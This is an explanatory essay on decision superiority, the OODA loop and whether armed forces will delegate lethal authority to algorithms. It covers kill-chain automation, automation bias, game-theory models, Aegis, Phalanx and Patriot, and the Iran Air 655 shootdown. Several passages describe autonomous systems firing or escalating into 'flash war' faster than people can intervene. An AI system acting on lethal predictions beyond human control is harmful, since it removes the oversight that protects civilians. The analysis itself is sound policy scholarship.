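# Decision superiority and the delegation of lethal authority to algorithms

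## What decision superiority means and how lethal decisions can be delegated

Decision superiority is the military aim of making better decisions than an opponent and carrying them out before the opponent can react. The US armed forces adopted the term in 2000, but commanders have always had this aim. A force that understands a battle sooner can hit a missile launcher before it drives away, or leave a position before the shells land. Armed forces once sought this advantage mainly through radios, radar, satellites and staff training. They now also seek it through software that finds targets and proposes plans, and through weapons that can open fire without a further human command.

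Lethal authority is the power to decide that a force will attack a particular person or object. Delegation here means giving a machine a step in the use of force that a person used to perform. Many officers, officials and scholars argue that armed forces seeking faster decisions come under pressure to delegate in this way, because people become the slowest part of the process. Judging that argument requires knowing which decisions it concerns, since a single air strike involves many.

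### Boyd's loop

Most writing on the subject starts from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who described decision-making as an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Boyd published very little and taught through long slide briefings. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) reproduces the August 1987 version of his slides. He began with air combat, where he wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy more quickly than its adversary while turning inside it. From this he drew the general rule that a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's cycle. An opponent who is still responding to the last move then has an outdated picture of the battle and becomes confused.

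In the loop, observation gathers information and orientation turns it into a picture of what is going on. Decision selects a response, and action carries it out, which changes the situation to be observed next. Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He held that heritage, culture, experience and unfolding circumstances all form orientation. A pilot who mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one can go through the other three steps quickly and shoot it down. In the sketch that Boyd drew in 1995 for *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, lines of "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation straight to action, so a trained person can often act without a separate decision. Boyd also labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test of it.

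The popular version is much simpler, with just four words in a circle. In an appendix to Boyd's slides, their editor, Grant Hammond, objects that Boyd never drew that circle and that it grossly oversimplifies the idea. The circle came from Boyd's associate Chet Richards, who, according to *The OODA Loop and Lean*, used it in a 1989 briefing at Lockheed, six years before Boyd made his own sketch. Because the circle presents the four steps as equal, going round faster seems the obvious way to improve, and many readers took that as the lesson. General Charles Krulak, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, summed up what he had learned from Boyd as "compressing time, using time as an ally", a line that Price (2023) quotes in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*.

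Boyd's slides repeatedly call for a faster tempo, so the emphasis on speed did not originate with Krulak. But the short version leaves out the possibility that the slower side wins. *Speed versus Quickness* works through such a case. Side A has slower loops than side B, but A can follow how B understands the situation, while B cannot follow how A does. A therefore controls the pace and shape of events, though B might use its speed to recover the initiative if A failed to press the advantage. The example is artificial and proves nothing about real wars, but it separates how fast a side goes through its loop from who holds the initiative, which the circle conflates.

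### Speed through subordinates

Boyd argued that every level of an army, from platoon to theatre, runs its own loop, and that the cycle lengthens as a commander tries to control more events in more detail. His remedy, taken from the German army of the Second World War, was to let the lower levels run at their own faster rhythm inside the slower pattern of the whole. He described the German idea of a mission as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave the subordinate wide freedom in how to achieve it. Before agreeing, the subordinate may object that the task is not feasible or that the resources are insufficient. Boyd added that this works only if officers share a common outlook, which takes years of training together.

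Armies now call this mission command. A commander states the purpose and leaves subordinates to choose the means. The commander's intent is the stated purpose and end state, and it guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit events. Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge so that a relief column can cross the river, but finds the bridge destroyed. A captain who knows the intent looks for another crossing without waiting for permission.

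Boyd's own way of gaining speed also delegated decisions, to junior officers. Whether machines help those officers or take over their choices is a question for the cases. Boyd distrusted the technical alternative. After a run of failures, including the aborted hostage rescue in Iran in 1980, he complained that the institution had responded with more sensors, computers and satellites, "all tied into one giant, fully informed, fully capable" system of command. He thought this treated hardware as the solution.

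### From decision superiority to decision dominance

*Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces network-centric warfare back to Boyd's OODA loop. Network-centric warfare was a US military programme of the mid-1990s to speed up decision cycles through shared information and precise weapons. In *Joint Vision 2020*, published in 2000, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called this aim decision superiority and defined it as "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react". Where there is no opponent, as in disaster relief, the standard is to act fast enough to shape the situation or respond to changes.

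The definition contains two tests, and a force can pass one but fail the other. It defines speed relative to the opponent, so a decision that takes an hour is fast enough if the enemy needs two hours to respond.

The Joint Chiefs defined information superiority as a force's ability to collect, process and distribute information without interruption while denying the enemy the same ability. "Decision superiority does not automatically result from information superiority", they warned in *Joint Vision 2020*; a force also needs suitable organisation and doctrine, training, experience and the right tools of command. They expected information systems to create friction and fog of their own. Turning superior information into a superior decision required "the commander's experience, knowledge, training, and judgment". They also foresaw that giving every rank the same detailed information might lead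 senior commanders to centralise control too much and might leave fairly junior leaders making decisions with strategic consequences.

Two decades later, the Army was using a new phrase, "decision dominance". In 2021 General John Murray, head of Army Futures Command, which then led the Army's modernisation, defined it as a commander's ability to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary", Breaking Defense reported in *Army's New Aim Is 'Decision Dominance'*. He called the definition a developing one. General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, illustrated the idea with an exercise from the year before, in which the Army had engaged targets in tens of seconds instead of the tens of minutes it used to need. The figure measures speed and doesn't show whether the decisions to fire were good.

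The reporter for Breaking Defense asked Murray whether this resembled the Future Combat System, a programme cancelled in 2009 whose slogan was that commanders would see, understand and act first. Murray replied that the older programme had fixed its requirements before anyone understood the technology, and that the Army was now experimenting first. His answer is reasonable on procurement, but it does not address the reporter's doubt about whether better networks produce better understanding.

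Army Futures Command (2021) used "Pursuing Decision Dominance" in the title of its concept for command and control in 2028, and *Army Communicator*, a journal of the Army's signal branch, still presents decision dominance as what the Army's next command network is meant to deliver. The term's meaning has changed a little. Lieutenant Colonel Kyle Barrett, in *From Tactical Edge to Global Reach*, defines it as "the ability to rapidly process information, assess conditions and coordinate responses". His definition keeps the demand for speed found in earlier definitions but drops the demand for better decisions and the comparison with an opponent. The Air Force tends to call much the same aim "decision advantage".

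All the services now attach these phrases to joint all-domain command and control, a plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who had just retired as the commander responsible for defending North America, wrote in *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* that the plan is best described by its purpose, decision superiority. His design would find authoritative data, move it to a shared cloud, fuse it into one picture and let machines draw conclusions from it. The machines would flag unusual events, predict what comes next and generate options with their likely consequences. He compares the result to giving a rookie quarterback a veteran's insight before each play.

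This is close to the system that Boyd complained about. It also departs from the Joint Chiefs' account of 2000, in which a commander's experience is the filter that turns information into a decision. O'Shaughnessy counts "idiosyncratic experience" among the limitations of human processing that machines can overcome, although leaders still make the choice in his design. His best evidence comes from the pandemic, when a model predicted an outbreak around Stamford, Connecticut, in April 2020 and his command sent medical teams before the reported cases climbed. That is one success, reported by the commander who sponsored the work, in a setting where nobody was trying to deceive the model.

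### One air strike through the kill chain

Joseph Welch, deputy to the head of Army Futures Command, explained decision dominance to reporters in terms of "an OODA loop or a killchain", according to DefenseScoop. The loop describes how anyone in a contest thinks and acts, while the kill chain lists the work that a force must do to find a target, strike it and assess the result. US airmen commonly divide the kill chain into six steps, which the table applies to an imagined strike on a truck-mounted missile launcher that has stopped under some trees and may soon move.

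| Step | What people do | What a machine can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Find | An analyst watching drone video notices a long vehicle in a wood | Software scans the video and **proposes** the vehicle as a possible launcher |
| Fix | Analysts establish what the vehicle is and exactly where it stands | Software combines video, radar and radio signals and **proposes** an identity and a position |
| Track | An operator keeps a drone's camera on the vehicle | Software follows the vehicle and passes it from one sensor to the next |
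| Target | Staff weigh it against other targets, choose an aircraft and weapon, check the rules and estimate harm to civilians; a commander approves | Software **ranks** the targets and **proposes** a weapon; if the rules allow it, software also **approves** the attack |
| Engage | A pilot confirms the target and releases the weapon | An aircraft or missile locates the launcher with its own sensors and **executes** the attack |
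| Assess | Analysts study new images and advise for or against a second strike | Software compares images from before and after and **proposes** a second strike |

Lethal authority formally sits in the fourth row, with the commander who approves, but the earlier rows limit what that commander can decide about. If software ranks ten vehicles by importance and the commander has time to consider three, the ranking excludes the other seven, though no regulation gave the software any authority over them. A mistake in the second row is worse, because if the software labels a timber lorry as a launcher, everyone after that point can work carefully and still kill the driver.

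Identification of this kind belongs to what Boyd called orientation, the part that worries Raska. He expects AI to strengthen observation and orientation by fusing data and recognising patterns, while automated processes increasingly direct decision and action. An opaque model trained on past data may interpret a scene faster but still add new confusion, because several systems of uneven reliability have interpreted each event before a person sees it. His account of the last stage, in which machines decide with limited human oversight, is a projection.

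In a trial that O'Shaughnessy describes, software had a more limited role. It helped to detect incoming missiles earlier than existing systems could, then presented an operator with ways to intercept them. The operator had the choice, and the interception by an F-22 fighter was virtual.

### Formal delegation and delegation in practice

Software of the kind O'Shaughnessy tested is a decision-support system, which proposes targets, plans or priorities for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Pentagon has used much the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. A human is commonly said to be "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the machine proceeds unless a supervising person stops it.

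Delegation is formal when a rule, an order or an equipment setting allows the machine to perform a step by itself. An outsider can in principle establish this from manuals, rules of engagement and the design of the system. Delegation in practice occurs when the rules still require a person's approval but the person gives it without any real review, so the machine's proposal determines the outcome.

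This second kind is much harder to prove. An officer who had to rule on 240 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift would have two minutes for each, with no breaks. That is ample time to decide whether a fast object on a radar screen is heading for a ship, but very little to decide whether a man in an apartment block is a fighter and who else is at home. An investigator would therefore want to know what the officer could see besides the machine's recommendation, and whether a refusal carried any penalty. The rate of refusals is limited evidence, because an officer who approves nearly everything may be failing to check, or may be checking properly while using software that is nearly always right.

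An officer may approve a machine's recommendation without review because of haste or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists distinguish two forms of this bias. In one, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, such as a timber crane plainly visible on the supposed launcher. In the other, a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it, such as a school bus parked behind the trees. Haste and automation bias call for different remedies, because more time would help an officer who has only two minutes but may not help one who sees no reason to look.

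## The argument that speed forces delegation, and its critics

Few of those who predict that armed forces will hand lethal decisions to machines present this as something to wish for. They argue that competition will leave no choice. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. The side that decides and acts faster wins.
2. People are the slowest part of the decision cycle.
3. Machines can do the people's part well enough.
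4. Rivals will use machines in this way.
5. Therefore a force that holds back loses.

The first four are premises, and anyone who rejects one of them can resist the conclusion. Different critics reject different ones.

### Work's warnings and "hyperwar"

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, publicly stated most of the argument's premises but resisted its conclusion. He was promoting the third offset strategy, a Pentagon plan to use artificial intelligence and autonomous machines to make up for the guided missiles that Russia and China had acquired. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he told a Washington think tank that the fighting in eastern Ukraine had revealed a "new speed of war, driven by automated battle networks". Ukrainian commanders had reported that artillery hit them within minutes after they turned on a radio. Work then hypothesized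 that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

Work wanted only people to decide when to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks at machine speed. In February 2016, he named missile defence, electronic warfare (such as the jamming of radars and radios) and cyber operations as areas where computers should act by themselves within strict limits (Breaking Defense, 2016). *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War* (Pellerin, 2016) quotes him as saying on 30 March, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision." The only exception was for "things that go faster than human reaction time". This exception has no fixed limit, because it covers more as weapons get faster and opponents automate.

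At the same event, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, Work said that other countries might give weapons the authority to kill. Authoritarian governments might like such weapons because they would keep control in the hands of a few leaders. In May he asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad", a remark reproduced in Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018). His question raises the possibility that a side could win by deciding first, even if it decides badly.

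John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, went further in 2017 in "On Hyperwar", an essay for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. C4ISRNET (2017) described the essay as a series of vivid scenes of war in which swarms of autonomous weapons find weak points in their targets and act without waiting for human decisions. Elsewhere Husain and Allen wrote that the main result of the new technology was "the minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war has required. Allen told a US military seminar in 2021 that hyperwar meant advancing technology accelerating conflict, and NSI's summary of the session put the time needed for an OODA loop in such a war at close to zero. Allen and Husain's *AI Will Change War* (2021) made a recommendation milder than their forecast, that the United States should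 reorganise to adopt safer and more explainable AI. Imagined scenes can make a prediction easy to grasp, but they are not evidence for it, and Husain had a commercial interest in the subject.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has also worked at the Pentagon, expects slower change. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his view as being that war will eventually move faster than humans can think and the incentive for speed will push people out of the loop, but that this will take decades.

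### A two-player illustration

The step from the premises to the conclusion resembles the prisoner's dilemma, an example from game theory in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two armies, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in the decision or delegate it. The numbers are invented. If only one army delegates, it gains g from being faster and its rival loses g. An army that delegates also loses e from its machines' errors. If both delegate, neither is faster and each loses e. The table lists A's result first.

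| | General case | g = 4, e = 1 | g = 4, e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A delegates | g − e, −g | 3, −4 | −1, −4 |
| Only B delegates | −g, g − e | −4, 3 | −4, −1 |
| Both delegate | −e, −e | −1, −1 | −5, −5 |

If B holds back, A gets g − e by delegating and 0 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets −e by delegating and −g by holding back. A should therefore delegate if g is greater than e, whatever B does. With g = 4 and e = 1, both armies delegate and finish at −1, though both would have finished at 0 if they had held back. A mutual promise to hold back would be fragile unless each army could check on the other, because an army that broke it alone would get 3.

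With g = 4 and e = 5, the advice reverses. Delegating gives −1 instead of 0 against a rival that keeps people in charge of the decision, and −5 instead of −4 against a rival that delegates. An army that holds back alone is still slower and suffers for it, but delegating as well would leave it worse off. So whether restraint loses depends on how the gain from speed compares with the harm from mistakes, which varies by military task.

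An army may still delegate when errors do this much harm if it cares only about finishing ahead of its enemy. If it alone delegates, with g = 4 and e = 5, it scores −1 and its rival scores −4, a lead of 3. In general, the lead is 2g − e, so such an army keeps delegating until e exceeds 2g, which here is 8. An army may also not fully count the harm that errors do to other people. If software mistakes civilians for fighters, the civilians suffer most of the harm, and the army may set e at 1 when the total harm is 6.

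### Speed and advantage

The premise that the faster side wins has its clearest support in the air combat Boyd started from, where two similar aircraft meet and each pilot has few things to watch. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, doubts that it holds in larger settings. A joint force contains many people whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another. Anyone who talks of outpacing the enemy's loop also assumes that the enemy thinks the same way and has similar information.

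Daniels is most persuasive on timing. A force gains by acting when its advantage over the opponent is greatest, and it can miss that moment by acting too early. An ambush party that fires on the first vehicle it sees might have caught the whole column by waiting a minute. Haste also makes bad information more harmful. If an enemy has planted false signals, a force that acts at once has no time to detect the deception before it fires.

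If speed matters only relative to the opponent's, as in *Joint Vision 2020*, extra speed helps little beyond a certain point. Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 30 seconds. Cutting the crew's response from 40 seconds to 20 may save the ship, while cutting it from 20 to 2 mostly leaves time for a second attempt. In the two-player example, g is therefore large near such a deadline and small far from it. An army choosing which building to bomb next week may have no deadline.

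Winning engagements faster may also fail to advance a state's larger aims. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, lists questions that a faster kill chain does not answer, such as when a state should sue for peace and which interests justify the deaths of its soldiers. He rejects the common compromise of automating only tactical decisions, because small actions can have strategic effects. For example, if a machine fires on the wrong patrol boat during a border dispute, two governments have to deal with the tactical error.

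Advocates of speed can have aims beyond faster decisions. Work told *Joint Force Quarterly* (2017) that the purpose was to achieve effects on the battlefield faster, and that faster decisions were only part of this. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that speed and skill in decision-making will prove decisive, but she also wants the Pentagon to measure decision quality and how well commanders can control escalation. She would have commanders adjust how closely people are involved in the machine's decisions as the tempo and danger change. She gives reasons for this but reports no trial of it.

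Fast machines can also give people more time. If software sorts a thousand reports in a minute, a commander has the rest of the hour to think about them. This is a good reply to the argument that speed forces delegation, as long as commanders use the time they save to think about each decision. If they use it to attack more targets, each decision gets no more thought than before.

### People as the bottleneck

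Whether people are the slowest part of the cycle depends on how long the other steps take. If a strike takes 60 minutes from detection to impact and a commander's approval accounts for 5 of them, removing the commander shortens the strike by about 8 per cent. Once better networks and missiles have cut the other 55 minutes to 5, the same 5-minute approval takes up half the total. The premise that people are the slowest part therefore becomes truer as the rest of the process speeds up.

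Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, take this further in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders a faster belt.

Hill and Gerras expect officers who face a stream of machine recommendations to find similar workarounds. Some will approve recommendations in bundles, so that one signature covers many choices they have not examined. Others will accept each recommendation without checking it properly, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer cases reach a person. In practice, these officers will be delegating decisions to the machine, whatever the rules require. Hill and Gerras conclude that the development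 and use of systems that can kill without human intervention is "probably inevitable".

This seriously challenges the view that a human signature is a sufficient safeguard. Johnson, though he opposes the conclusion, cites studies in which people deferred to machines more readily under stress and time pressure. But in the comedy, the supervisor has the belt sped up. Defenders can't control the pace of an incoming missile, but an army that uses software to nominate targets can nominate fewer of them or assign more officers to review them. Those officers are a bottleneck only at the rate their superiors chose. Hill and Gerras assume that nobody can slow the pace, which is true of only some military tasks.

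Evidence that people check badly under pressure does not prove that machines would decide well alone. Both sides cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, where one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Hill and Gerras fear that officers' improvisations will set off such accidents. Johnson counts learning algorithms among the tightly coupled systems. In his view, removing the officer eliminates one source of error but also some of the slack that might let a person notice another.

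### Prediction and judgment

In a 2020 paper for Brookings, a Washington research institute, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay dispute the premise that machines can do people's part well enough. They observe that the recent advances in AI are advances in prediction, which means inferring missing information from data. Machines may be able to replace people when a decision is well defined and relevant data are plentiful. War seldom meets these conditions, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to increase the need for military personnel.

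Judgment, by contrast, is deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Suppose p is the predicted probability that a vehicle is a missile launcher, V is the value of destroying a launcher, and C is the harm of hitting a harmless lorry. V and C are judgments. An attack does more good than harm on average when pV > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(V + C). To use invented numbers again, if V is 1 and C is 5, p must be above 0.83. If C is 20, p must be above 0.95.

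Software can estimate p, but it cannot determine V or C from any amount of drone video, because they depend on what the war is for, how much weight a government gives to the driver's life, and whether a ceasefire starts tomorrow. With the same estimate of 0.9, the attack is therefore justified in one case and ruled out in the other.

Johnson also gives reasons to distrust the estimate. Predictions get worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war, or where an enemy has tampered with the data, and enemies try to change the rules on which a model learned. He argues that AI cannot reliably complement commanders, let alone replace them, in understanding a strategic situation. He does not establish this, because his case rests mainly on theory and he concedes that AI can make some standardised work, such as logistics and satellite navigation, faster and more accurate. AI models have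 also improved a great deal since 2022, but there are still no data about wars that have never happened.

Work's evidence in favour of machines came from cases where people worked with them. In 2015 he cited a chess contest ten years earlier in which two amateurs with three computers had beaten both grandmasters and machines. According to Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), he later pointed to a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers with AI assistance beat veterans working without it. Axios took the result as a sign that people and machines together can do better than either alone. But the game as described had no machine-only team, so it could not show that people with machines do better than machines alone, or whether the software could have made the decisions by itself.

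Hill and Gerras reply that critics compare machines with an idealised officer. They doubt that human decisions are inherently better, and suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than an officer advised by an AI. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and colleagues, who found that people judged job applicants to be less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm rather than an analyst had selected them. If officers came to see targets in the same way, machine advice could make their decisions harsher. Findings about job applicants may not hold for targets, however, and Hill and Gerras point to no existing system that weighs human risk as they propose.

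### Acting on a prediction

Sam White, deputy director of the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, believes armed forces are already replacing Boyd's loop with what he calls "predict-act". White (2026) describes three stages. In the first, software merges observation and orientation into instant recognition. In the second, it forecasts what the enemy will do. In the third, it acts automatically once its confidence in a forecast passes a threshold that a person set beforehand.

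White objects that going straight from prediction to action removes the feedback through which the loop corrected itself. The system may also predict correctly without understanding why, so an enemy who learns what triggers it can use false signs to provoke the response they want.

White overstates the loss of feedback. His examples include air-defence systems, which keep tracking a target while they engage it. But an automatic engagement can lack a second check on whether the object is a proper target, which orientation is supposed to establish.

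White accepts that people can exercise judgment in advance by setting the threshold, which is C/(V + C) in the calculation above. He would have commanders raise it almost to certainty when a crisis is unclear and lower it in fast defensive fighting. Whoever sets it must still guess how much harm a mistake will do on the day the system fires. A confidence score of 0.95 is useful only if the system is right 95 times in 100 against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

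### Rivals and mutual delegation

In 2015 Work offered two pieces of evidence for the premise that rivals will delegate. The Soviet Union had conceived of a fully automated system for finding and striking targets, and the chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, had said that a fully robotic unit able to operate independently might soon be possible. Both concern plans and expectations, as do the Chinese military writings that foresee machines taking over the decision loop. Four years later, arguing with campaigners against "killer robots", Work said in Breaking Defense (2019), "The weapon doesn't exist!" He meant a weapon that chose its own targets without any human direction or supervision, a much narrower definition than the one in the Pentagon's policy.

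Work also doubted that full automation would serve an authoritarian rival well. In the 2015 speech, he predicted that American troops, used to taking the initiative, would beat the troops of such a state. In terms of the two-player example, he was betting that e exceeds g in most of warfare, and with his question about Terminators he was asking what happens if that bet is wrong. Rivals might also delegate just because each expects the other to. Johnson notes that several scholars expect the supposed benefits of moving first to produce this self-fulfilling spiral.

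If both sides delegate, the harm may exceed the sum of their separate errors. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which machines escalate a conflict too fast for people to control. White compares the risk to the stock market's Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when, by his account, competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars in minutes. In his military version, a faulty sensor leads one side's system to predict an attack and strike first, which triggers the other side's system. No outside authority can suspend a war the way an exchange can suspend trading.

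This danger changes the two-player example. If g = 4 and e = 1 as before, but each army loses a further 4 when both delegate, then an army whose rival delegates gets −5 by delegating too and −4 by holding back, so it should hold back. If the rival holds back, delegating still brings 3. Each army would then want to delegate first and leave the other to hold back. That contest is itself dangerous, but holding back is no longer always the worse choice.

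White proposes several safeguards against such a spiral. Systems would default to a defensive or standby posture when uncertain, specialist teams would try to deceive their own side's software, and staffs would have to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind machine-made plans. Work's safeguard was testing. He told Breaking Defense (2017) that nobody had yet networked enough AI systems to see how they would interact, and that operational tests should establish whether the machines reliably did what their users expected. An army can run such tests on its own systems, but a flash war would arise between those systems and the enemy's, which it cannot include in the tests.

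## Air and missile defence, where short warning times led to automatic fire

When Work exempted missile defence from his rule that people should decide when to kill, he was describing an old practice. Since the early 1980s, US warships and air-defence batteries have had weapons that can open fire without a further human command. Missile defence best supports the argument from speed, because some attacks leave too little time for anyone to approve a response.

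### The time budget

Because the earth is curved, a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile skimming the waves at 10 metres until it comes within about 31 kilometres. If the radar detects the missile at 30 kilometres, a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, will reach the ship in 100 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it will take 33 seconds.

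The crew must decide sooner than that because its own missile needs time to reach the attacker, preferably far enough away to leave time for a second shot. The crew must fire within (D − d)/v − d/u seconds of detection, where v is the attacker's speed, D the distance at which the radar detects it, u the defending missile's speed and d the distance at which the crew wants the two to meet. If D is 30 kilometres, d is 10 kilometres and u is 1,000 metres a second, the crew has 57 seconds against the slower attacker but only 12 against the faster one. Tripling the attacker's speed thus removes nearly four-fifths of the decision time. If four fast missiles arrive together, an officer who decides on them one at a time has three seconds for each.

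In 12 seconds, someone already watching the right screen can press a button, but does not have time to question a doubtful identification, try the radio and consult a superior.

### Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot

Aegis is the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and it can track many objects at once. In manual operation, the crew chooses each target and orders each shot. In semi-automatic operation, the computer prepares an engagement and a person authorises it. In automatic operation, the system fires at any tracked object that meets criteria the officers have loaded beforehand, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. A captain might allow automatic fire only at objects that approach from the north, fly below 100 metres and exceed 250 metres a second. The captain then exercises judgment before the attack, by considering what else could fit that description.

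Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar on the same mount. It engages missiles within roughly 1.5 kilometres of the ship, a distance that a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds and one at 900 in less than two. In manual mode, the mount searches for and tracks targets, but an operator gives the order to fire. In automatic mode, it also evaluates the target, fires and checks whether the target is still coming. The crew decides when to switch on automatic mode, and a "hold fire" setting stops the gun.

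Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile system, has only two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode an operator is in the loop, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and Patriot fires unless someone stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to intervene. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. Crews used it against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991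 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to direct. After this apparent success, according to Hawley, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation report and his superiors' comments. One of them, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Persian Gulf as protection against Iran's Silkworm missiles. He put the missiles' flight time at "a matter of seconds", whereas the airliner was in the air for seven minutes.

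Throughout those minutes the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the control room. The crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. Intelligence had warned of an attack around 4 July. The flight took off 27 minutes late.

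| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 81 km | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 6,160 ft | The supervisor sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 ft | The air-warfare officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
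| 06:52 | 37 km | About 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 30 km | 11,230 ft | Within seconds an operator begins to report falling altitude; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 19 km | 12,950 ft | Two missiles leave the ship; several operators later remember the aircraft at 6,000–8,000 ft |

The F-14 report came from a mix-up over identification codes. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, military and civil aircraft reply to a radio signal with a code. The airliner sent only a civil code, and Aegis recorded no other. But when the supervisor selected the airliner on his screen, his separate IFF display began reading replies from around the airfield, and it stayed on that area as the aircraft flew away. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor left the display there for almost 90 seconds, and that a military aircraft on the ground could have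 sent the military code.

The altitude reports are harder to explain, because the operator who reported the aircraft descending had a display that showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. Fogarty thought the operator might also have confused distance with altitude. Faulty memory made the record less accurate still, as one supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its true altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

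The captain's chief adviser on air attack passed on the report of a descent without checking the display in front of him, where he would have seen the error at a glance. He knew the operators were reliable and said, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes when he turned the firing key himself.

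Fogarty found no negligence. He thought that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring its warnings.

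Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. This supports automation up to a point, because Aegis showed the correct altitude when the crew had it wrong. But Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner depends on the firing criteria. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have saved it, while a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within 20 kilometres and ignored warnings would have destroyed it. The public cannot check what the ship's own settings would have done, because the section on combat-system doctrine is blank in the published report.

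The frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometres away, is a better comparison. Its captain watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. The Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not heading for it, so its crew had less reason to expect an attack. Two of its operators recognised a regular passenger flight and recalled telling their watch officer, who did not remember hearing them. On the Vincennes, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the officer who suggested the aircraft was an airliner, but a petty officer's repeated and increasingly loud warnings carried more weight.

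The equipment contributed to the misreading. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding it. He also wanted the IFF display to follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected. Either change might have prevented one of the two errors without delegating anything to the machine.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

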